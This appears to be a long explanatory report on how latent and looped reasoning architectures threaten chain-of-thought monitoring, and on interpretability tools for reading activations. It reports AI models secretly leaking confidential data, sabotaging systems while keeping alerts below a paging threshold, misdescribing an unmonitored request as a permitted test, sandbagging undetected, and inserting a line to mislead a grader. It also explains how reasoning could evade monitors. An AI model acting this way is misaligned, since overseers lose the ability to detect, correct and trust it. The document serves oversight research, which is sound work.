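On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its own tests showed "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could judge the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. About two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had cited an unnamed source in describing Astra as a looped model, which can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is looped. The published evidence does not establish that looping made Astra hard to monitor, although commentators often draw that conclusion from the two reports.

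### What OpenAI found in its tests

OpenAI reran the monitorability evaluations it had introduced in December 2025 on Astra, using Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. The monitor saw either the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or all of these. It did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it read only the chain of thought, and generally did worse when it saw everything. It did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only actions and outputs.

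Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than Sol, with more of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared long chains of the same length, much of the gap closed in several tests. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in health questions that included a patient's opinion. There, Astra's reasoning gave an apparently independent justification for an answer that the added material had influenced.

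Astra's better action-only scores are only partly good news. In two tests, Astra showed a real improvement, more often acknowledging what had influenced its answers. In another test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures from a document. Sol used acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put the figures in encoded comments that stood out. Astra was easier to catch because it hid the figures badly, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to hide them.

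Astra was also much better at controlling its chain of thought. On CoT-Control, OpenAI's test of this ability, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning in 60.9 percent of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and then answered correctly.

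This control had limits. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. When Astra secretly solved an extra mathematics problem during another task, a monitor that saw everything and knew what to look for always noticed. OpenAI therefore suggests that evasion may be largely confined to misconduct that requires no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, comparing the model with a revolutionary who knows that the secret police read his notebook, so he uses it for train times and keeps the plot in his head. On this view, Astra could write down the harmless parts of its reasoning and still leave out the incriminating parts.

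OpenAI released Astra mainly because it judged the model better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. The comparison is fair only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's violations, so evidence of good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model is less monitorable. For example, if the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's violations and only 40 percent of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and nearly all the improvement would disappear. These catch rates are invented, and the real gap between them is probably smaller, because many serious violations, such as deleting a user's data, are visible in the model's actions.

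### The dispute over Astra's architecture

A person with knowledge of Astra's development told The Information that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Kahn (2026) collected reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out how much the Hugging Face investigators had relied on chains of thought. Several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

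The red line was informal, and no company had signed a binding promise to avoid particular designs. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had argued that developers should preserve the ability to monitor written reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that "confused reporting" could set off a race into unmonitorability, and that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker, but for reasons that did not depend on changes of architecture. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three such reasons a few days later:

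- Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages during training.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable without written reasoning.

Kahn treats looping in Astra as a fact and reports that OpenAI staff said they had limited it. In the statements he quotes directly, staff neither confirm nor deny that Astra uses looping. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, thinks Astra very likely uses some looping, but notes that Pachocki's "factor of two" could equally describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

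Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher, rejected the stronger claim that the company was using "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in activations that people cannot read. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that no leading company had yet trained a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model, and that the day one did would be among the darkest in current AI. Both statements could be consistent with a model that loops a few times per token and still relies on a written chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed the evidence through October and found that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the looping and that nobody had confirmed latent reasoning in any frontier model.

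It is also unclear whether the architecture contributed to the fall in monitorability. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's increased control over its reasoning. Korbak went further and attributed the whole fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. But most of that fall came from shorter chains of thought, and later OpenAI research found that some architectural changes let models do more without writing out their reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research consider the cause unclear but think greater depth could be a significant factor.

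Raschka finds the shorter reasoning unsurprising because more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and few people would call Sol opaque for using fewer. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is larger than earlier trends would predict, so something else must have changed. It adds that OpenAI's explanation would be more worrying if it were right, because a developer can remove a loop but is unlikely to give up capability. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the loop and one without, could settle the question, but only a company with OpenAI's resources could do this at Astra's scale.

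### Carrying a thought from one pass to the next

An ordinary model finishes each forward pass with a vector, a long list of numbers, which it uses to choose a single token. A result from the top of the network can return to the bottom only through that token.

This route carries little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most log₂(200,000), or about 17.6 bits, and usually much less. If a reader could predict the text with a perplexity of 4, each token would add only two bits on average. A vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 131,072 bits, about 7,400 times the token's maximum. Much less of this is usable, because many of the numbers vary together and the network must have learned to read whatever they encode. Still, a vector can represent several possibilities at once, such as Tuesday being likely and Thursday possible, whereas writing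 "Tuesday" commits the model to one day.

A looped model delays the choice of a token by running its layers several times first. A latent-reasoning model can skip the choice altogether and feed the vector back as its next input. For an assumed network of 60 layers, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | What happens before the next readable token | Layers applied in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | One pass | 60 |
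| Looped model with eight loops | Eight passes through the same layers | 480 |
| Latent-reasoning model with 1,000 steps | The final vector returns as input after each step | 60,000 |

An ordinary model can also work through 480 layers in sequence, but it has to write seven tokens along the way. A monitor can read those tokens, although they may not reveal much.

### Coconut, an early latent-reasoning model

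Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads a question as ordinary text, followed by a marker that switches it to latent mode.
2. At the end of the pass, it keeps the final vector instead of converting it into a token.
3. It uses this vector as the next input, in the place where the representation of a token would normally go, and runs the network again.
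4. After a number of these steps, a second marker switches it back to text, and it writes the answer.

The researchers first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages. Training could trace an error in the answer back through every vector and adjust the network to make each one more useful to the next pass, but nothing in this process favoured vectors that people could understand.

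Ordinary models do not receive this kind of training on their notes, because such adjustments cannot pass back through the step where the model picks a token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, consider this difference important for monitoring. Reinforcement learning can also distort written reasoning, but it mostly searches among texts the model already tends to produce, which derive from human writing. Training that adjusts vectors directly is not constrained by a starting point in human writing.

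### Looped models in 2025 and 2026

Geiping and colleagues published a recurrent-depth model in 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. The Information linked Astra's reported technique to this work. As Raschka explains, the model has only eight distinct layers. Two opening layers process the input. Four shared layers then combine the result with a working state, update that state and repeat. They receive the processed input again in every loop, so the model does not have to preserve the question in its working state. Two closing layers turn the final state into a token. With n loops, the model applies

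2 + 4n + 2

layers per token, which comes to 132 layers for 32 loops and 260 for 64.

The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. Scores on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight loops, while scores in mathematics and programming kept improving with more loops. Looping gives the model more computation per token, and the model can still write a chain of thought.

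Critics worry more about the adjustable loop count than about the loop itself. A 60-layer network looped twice has about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer network, and there is no obvious reason for it to be harder to monitor. But the operator of a model like Geiping's can increase the number of loops after training by changing a setting, which can't be done with the layers of an ordinary model. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could massively increase hidden reasoning this way if it pursued the technique.

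So far, the economics favour few loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. In September 2026, the SMELT study tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and repeated the middle half of their layers once. It estimated that looping saved 6.8 to 18 percent of training compute at the same quality. Kahn cites savings of 50 to 90 percent from other studies, but SMELT held compute per token, total size and memory roughly equal, so it is probably a better guide to what a large developer would gain. At that scale, a 10 percent saving is worth enough money to justify a second pass, but it gives little reason to run a hundred. Better training methods could change that, and results from SMELT's largest models, at 54 billion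 parameters, may not hold for much larger ones.

The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, may be harder for overseers to recognise as a problem. After each token, it mixes the previous pass's final vector with the new token and uses the combination as its next input. The model writes a readable chain of thought while also carrying information from token to token outside the text. In a model with one billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on a mathematics test without reducing accuracy, though the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions. An overseer could not assume that long reasoning had to pass through the text, even if the text looked normal.

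Unusual designs can still be transparent. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens together and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but cautions that later latent-reasoning models may not.

### Have models not always reasoned out of sight?

Some researchers thought the reaction to Astra was excessive. Every language model does a lot of computation between tokens, and one commentator quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* compared looping to adding a few more layers. On this view, overseers have always worked with partial evidence, and looping only slightly changes how much they have.

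Whether this is right depends on how much reasoning can take place between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They describe the computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark the interpretable points. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between those points, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that produces the same results.

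Only operations that must run one after another add depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 13. In a tiny network with one input, two inner layers of four units each and one output, the three stages need 2, 4 and 3 steps, for a depth of 9. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. These were 4,490 for the smallest of the four Gemma 3 models they examined and 11,662 for the largest. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high.

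Sheffield and colleagues use a slightly different set of operations and give an approximate formula for ordinary models:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of each vector, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Eight loops would raise it to 41,280, and 1,000 latent steps to 5.16 million. Among open models with a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

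For an ordinary model, this depth stays the same whether it writes ten tokens or a million, apart from a small effect of context length. Saving notes as text or exchanging text messages with other agents does not increase it, because the count restarts with each written token. In a latent-reasoning model, depth grows with every step. The objection therefore holds for a model that loops two or three times, but not for one that can reason indefinitely without writing.

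Pachocki's statement would put Astra near the ordinary end, which is reassuring, though less so than "within a factor of two" suggests. Open models have hardly grown deeper since GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's other recent models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling the depth would match years of growth in ordinary models.

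Pachocki also didn't say in his short reply whether he was measuring depth for one token or for a whole run. The two can differ in a looped model. Geiping and colleagues describe a memory-saving method in which the early loops for one token can read results from the late loops for previous tokens. Information can then return to the start of the loop without passing through a written token, so the hidden chain can lengthen as the model writes, even with few loops per token. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's design for outsiders to check whether this applies to it.

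Depth also doesn't measure how well a model uses it. UK AISI first estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon at about 30 minutes, as reported in *Astra is hard to monitor*, and at about 40 minutes in a later study. Both estimates are several times the best earlier result, although Astra's depth probably rose threefold at most. Training must have taught the model to do more with each layer, unless the test problems were partly familiar to it. Low depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but some dangerous plans may need only a few. A chain of thought that training has made incomprehensible still counts as text under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, so a model could have low depth and still be nearly impossible to monitor.

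The measure's main advantage is that a developer can calculate depth from a design before training begins, when the plan is still easy to change, whereas monitorability tests need a finished model. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report depth alongside those tests, preferably as a multiple of a public model's depth calculated in the same way. Pachocki made this kind of comparison with GPT-4, but GPT-4's architecture is also secret.

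### What overseers would lose

If a future agent did nearly all of its reasoning in activations, the first thing a text monitor would see is the action. Today a monitor may read that an agent plans to disable a backup and stop it before it sends the command. Without that warning, the monitor would have only the command to judge, in the moment before it runs, even though an engineer might issue the same command for a good reason.

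Investigators would lose even more, since their main task is to explain past events. Greenblatt said that the Hugging Face inquiry had relied heavily on chains of thought, and that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubted that the investigators could have uncovered half of what they did in that case. The falsified records support these judgements, because agents wrote in their reasoning what they were forging. Greenblatt pointed out that agents with extensive latent reasoning could have planned a consistent false account without writing down that it was false.

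A company could store the activations, but they would take up far more space than the text. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and two bytes per number, one token produces 983,040 bytes, or about 1 MB. A million tokens would need about 1 TB, compared with about 4 MB for the text. Eight loops would raise this to about 8 TB. For the Hugging Face transcripts, at the illustrative total of 2.6 billion tokens, a single pass per token would produce about 2.6 petabytes of activations, compared with about 10 GB of text.

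Other options need less storage. Keeping one vector per token would take only about 16 GB per million tokens, though it would omit most of the computation. For an ordinary or looped model, a company can also keep the text and recompute the activations later, because the same model given the same tokens should produce nearly the same numbers. Recomputing is less dependable for latent reasoning, because small numerical differences between machines can build up over thousands of steps when the model doesn't remove them by picking a token. Either way, someone has to preserve the exact model and let investigators run it, which did not happen in the Hugging Face inquiry.

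Outside review would also become harder. Anyone with a transcript can read it, quote it and compare it with the company's account. An outsider given a petabyte of numbers needs the model, special tools and a lot of computing power to learn anything from them. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified third parties access to raw chains of thought and details of the architecture. They put this first among five proposed disclosures because outsiders need it to check the other four: whether the reasoning is readable, whether it is faithful, how much harm the monitor misses, and how much reading the chain of thought adds to reading actions alone.

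Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that none reported all five items, although each had appeared in at least one company's reports. Ordinary users would notice little difference if models stopped writing down their reasoning, because OpenAI has hidden most raw reasoning from them since its first reasoning model. Pachocki says this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure during training. Outside reviewers already need a company's permission to read a model's chain of thought, and if the model reasoned entirely in activations, that permission would not let them see its reasoning.

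### Agents that exchange activations

Agents could also send one another vectors instead of text. A message of 100 tokens carries at most about 1,760 bits, while a single vector of the assumed size can hold 74 times as much. This would work best between copies of one model, because the same numbers mean the same thing in each copy. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were such copies. Different models would need a trained translator between them.

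Mallen expects groups of agents to adopt such communication if models become able to reason privately for long periods, because it would be more efficient. He also thinks companies would then have to give up a lot to return to text. No agents at a leading company are known to communicate this way. The software around today's agents passes text between them, so a developer would have to build the new channel, or agents would have to gain control over the systems that run their models. Developers can therefore keep messages in text even if they adopt looped models, which would preserve a readable record at the points where agents divide up work.

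Depth would increase greatly if agents exchanged activations instead of text, because the count restarts with each text message but continues when activations pass from one agent to the next. If ten agents each did 1,000 latent steps and passed on their activations, the assumed model's depth would rise from 5.16 million to 51.6 million. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure separates ordinary models from deeply recurrent ones but largely misses the further change when recurrent models switch from exchanging text to exchanging activations. Overseers would need to track that change separately, since a group of agents that reason in activations is much easier to investigate if they still communicate in text.

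### What would remain

Agents would still have to act through commands, file changes and requests to other computers, and their messages to people and finished work would still be readable. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that this evidence is very useful for oversight. The company told Astra to complete a coding task and secretly sabotage copies of OpenAI's own systems, for example by disabling monitoring or moving protected model weights. Monitors given Astra's actions caught far more of the sabotage than monitors given only its chain of thought. A monitor given everything and tuned to flag anything suspicious missed almost none of it.

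Such a monitor also produces false alarms, which limits its use on millions of ordinary runs. OpenAI's production system pages the security team only when an alert is serious enough, and Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that threshold. In one case, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored server and described the change as a permitted test. Even a specialised monitor with the full record did not flag this.

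Misconduct is hardest to detect from a model's actions when it involves deliberately doing a job badly. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems in a test of dangerous abilities but could have solved 80. The 20 deliberate failures would look like honest mistakes. An overseer might become suspicious if the model had solved similar problems elsewhere, but the answers alone would not show whether it was trying. Without written reasoning, researchers would have to look for evidence of intent in the model's activations, if they can learn to read them.

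## Reading activations when there is no text to read

Nobody appears to have read the activations of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page outside report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them. This may be partly because the tools are young. Henry cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

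Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers can test most directly whether it could replace reading a model's written reasoning by studying small latent-reasoning models, which reason in vectors instead of text, because they can give these models problems with known solutions and look for the steps in the vectors.

### Finding the steps of a calculation

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, that reasons in six latent vectors before it answers. They trained it with CODI, a method that teaches one network to solve problems both with written steps and with latent vectors. CODI also trains the network's internal state just before the answer to be similar in both modes.

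The test problems all took three steps. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.

The researchers looked for these numbers with the logit lens, which applies the model's last operation, scoring every possible next token, to vectors that the model would not normally convert into text. The third latent vector gave 8 and the fifth gave 16, and the same two positions held the intermediate results across 1,000 problems. Most of the other vectors gave nothing intelligible.

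A number can be present in a vector without affecting the answer, so the researchers also replaced vectors, a method called activation patching. Accuracy did not change when they replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate result, but it fell when those problems had different results. They also checked whether swaps changed the answer as predicted. For instance, replacing a vector for 16 with one for 20 should change the final answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often after these swaps than after swaps with a random vector, though not in most cases.

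These tests are good evidence that the two vectors store intermediate results and that the model uses them. But the model also worked from the question itself. When the researchers blurred the numbers in its representation of the question, leaving it only the latent vectors, it got about 20 percent of the problems right, compared with 55 percent normally. The decoded steps were also clear on problems the model got wrong. An overseer would have seen correct steps followed by a wrong answer, with no sign of where the mistake occurred.

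### Do the decoded steps explain the answer?

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested more models and compared their decoding results against a baseline. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-2 Small, with both CODI and Coconut. For each arithmetic problem, they took the ten most likely tokens at every latent position and searched them for a complete known solution with its steps in a possible order.

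When the search could also use numbers from the question, it found a solution in 65 to 93 percent of the problems that the models answered correctly. It found solutions to unrelated problems only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so chance does not explain most of the matches. For problems that the models answered incorrectly, it found a correct solution in 24 to 36 percent.

An investigator usually has no known solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that works without one. It picks a calculation that could have produced a decoded number, changes one number in the question and checks whether the decoded number changes as that calculation predicts. In the best case, it confirmed a full chain of steps for 93 percent of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67 percent if each had to pass all three. With Coconut, the share of confirmed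 chains was up to 49 percentage points lower for the larger model than for GPT-2 Small.

Their method works less often on wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs to understand. Its failure could still serve as a warning, because an answer with no recoverable reasoning is more likely to be wrong. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the good results may come from training the models on written solutions, and may not hold for models that learn latent reasoning in other ways.

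Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, questioned whether decodable steps come from latent reasoning at all. They trained a control model in the same way as Coconut but gave it fixed filler tokens in place of vectors carried from one step to the next. The logit lens found correct intermediate results in this "pause" model more often than in CODI, although it should have found them less often if they came from latent reasoning. On logic puzzles, the pause model also reproduced a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as evidence that Coconut explores several paths at once.

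Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent steps altogether and measured accuracy again:

| Model (all based on GPT-2 Small) | Logic puzzles, with and without latent steps | Arithmetic, with and without latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% and 97.8% | 35.7% and 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% and 80.0% | 41.8% and 25.6% |
| Pause model | 95.4% and 95.6% | 26.4% and 21.4% |

The latent steps made almost no difference on the logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same, and *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* reports that Coconut reached 96.6 percent accuracy without any latent tokens. Decoding those vectors and presenting the result as the model's reasoning would have explained something the model did not need. The vectors clearly mattered on arithmetic, so the numbers decoded from them are more credible.

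Other results are more encouraging. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of tests and concluded that latent vectors hold compressed but faithful representations of reasoning. In a short project on BlueDot's blog, the logit lens showed answers changing from wrong to right over successive loops of Huginn-3.5B, the looped model that Geiping and colleagues built. However, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* examined a design that learns from puzzles and their answers without written steps, and tried to explain why standard tools fail to make sense of it. That is only one unusual model, but it suggests that other models' vectors are easier to interpret because they developed from text.

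### Probes

Arithmetic leaves numbers to look for. Overseers would more often want to know whether an agent is deceiving someone, and a probe is the simplest way to look for this in activations. It is a small classifier that reads one property from a vector:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The number b is added to that sum, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the total into a probability. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b is −1, then w·h is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, the total is 1, and the probe's estimated probability of deception is 73 percent.

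Researchers fit w and b to labeled examples. To get the labels, they can tell a model to lie in some conversations and be honest in others, or check whether the agent edited the tests in each programming run. They can also have people or AI models read and label transcripts, but this works much less well once the transcripts no longer include the reasoning.

A probe detects only what its training examples represent. One trained on lies that an agent was instructed to tell may have learned to detect the instruction rather than the lie. It might then miss a lie that the agent chose to tell, and its score would not show this. A probe trained to detect deception would also probably not have flagged agents whose only reason for joining the Hugging Face attack was that their peers were doing it.

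Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks, such as predicting what a model would do next, on which a GPT-5.2 monitor that read the reasoning did poorly in unfamiliar conditions. Probes often did better, but so did a simple count of word frequencies, which suggests that part of the probes' advantage came from training on labelled examples rather than from access to activations.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time. Detecting reward hacking is a promising use for probes because code can often confirm whether a hack took place, so the labels need not depend on anyone's interpretation of the model's intentions.

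### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of properties to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few standard directions, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d are the same for every activation, and only the strengths f vary. There may be many thousands of directions, but training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total strength, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. To learn what a feature represents, researchers look at the passages in which it is strongest. If these all mention bridges, they label the feature "bridges". The label is a human or AI judgement, and the feature may respond to something narrower or broader than the label suggests.

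*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case in which features helped. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. When the researchers traced which features influenced the answer, they found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the calculator returned its result. It outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the calculator's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and used it instead of the calculator's.

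An autoencoder can also miss a concept that is rare in the text it learned from. A list of features alone does not explain what the model is doing, either. The researchers could interpret "numbers ending in 91" here only because they knew the sum.

### Models that describe activations in words

Some researchers now train language models to take activations as input and explain them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes models that answer questions about another model's activations. The question contains a placeholder for each activation, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software scales the activation to the same length as the oracle's own internal state and adds it to that state. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and tasks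 where it guesses the text just before or after an activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, on concealed instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52. But in one of the three tests, prompting the model to finish a sentence like "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

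An oracle can answer well without having read the model's thinking. *Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If someone asks whether an agent intends to deceive a customer, the oracle might recover a conversation about refunds and make a plausible guess. An investigator who already has the transcript would learn nothing new.

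Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, need no questions. They consist of two models that both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and corrects the reconstructor's errors.

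The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Before this training, both models are first trained on summaries that Claude wrote, which brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. The finished models reach 0.6 to 0.8. Without the initial training on summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose, because the reward does not require descriptions that people can understand.

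### What the descriptions revealed about frontier models

Anthropic has used these autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The system card for Mythos Preview describes a training task that forbade macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Its written output did not explain why, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead it.

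Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The case is persuasive because the researchers could confirm the cause in the training data, without relying on the autoencoder.

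Researchers can use the same method to look for suspicions that a model does not write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs in 16 percent of runs of a destructive coding test that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26 percent on a standard programming benchmark and under 1 percent in real conversations. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test.

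In Anthropic's blackmail test, this procedure found less suspicion than the model's own text contained, because the model expressed suspicion in only a small part of each response. If a suspicion is visible in 1 percent of tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60 percent of the time.

Anthropic also had AI investigators examine a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded its answers. The investigators had to find the motive behind the model's dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, they succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3 percent without them. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive. Natural language autoencoders therefore helped, but most attempts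 with them still failed to find a motive that had been trained into the model on purpose.

### Fluent descriptions and false details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. An AI judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text the model had been reading. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. In one case, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three wrong names.

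The descriptions were still informative enough that another AI model, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. This is possible because a description with a false detail can still convey the text's theme. If the text is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king from that dynasty still helps the reconstructor, so training rewards it.

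The share of unsupported claims probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. A description might include a word the model expects next, which is not in the text but could well be in the activation. But a reader cannot tell which details to believe from how confidently the verbalizer wrote them. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their Claude versions. Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward, which slowed the increase but still did not require claims to be true.

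Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and they try to confirm important findings by other means. This is sensible for forming hypotheses but less helpful if an investigator needs a specific fact, such as which file an agent meant to delete, because the descriptions are least reliable on details.

### Checking a reading without a text

The false claims about Jonn Hart were easy to catch because the source text was available. Researchers have no such text for checking a claim that a model suspects a test or plans to hide an error. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model is thinking, but researchers can compare it with activations. If models reason in vectors instead, researchers will lose that comparison when they depend on activations most.

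Researchers can partly get around this by changing a situation in a way that should affect the model's belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, and the signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests. This supports the view that the descriptions track suspicion, but it does not show whether a model was suspicious in any particular run, or how strongly.

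Researchers can also change the activations, as Cywinski and colleagues did with numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this when Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They edited the description of the model's activations to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed predictably about half the time. It would be harder to use this method to test a suspected plan to sabotage a company, because researchers would have to know what the agent should do without the plan.

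Finding nothing is even harder to interpret. In the study of Haiku 3.5, the output of an autoencoder trained near the middle of the network included the hidden motive, while the output of others trained two-thirds of the way through included the odd habits but not the motive. An investigator with only the later layer might have concluded that the habits had no common cause. A verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor.

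### Ten bad runs in a million

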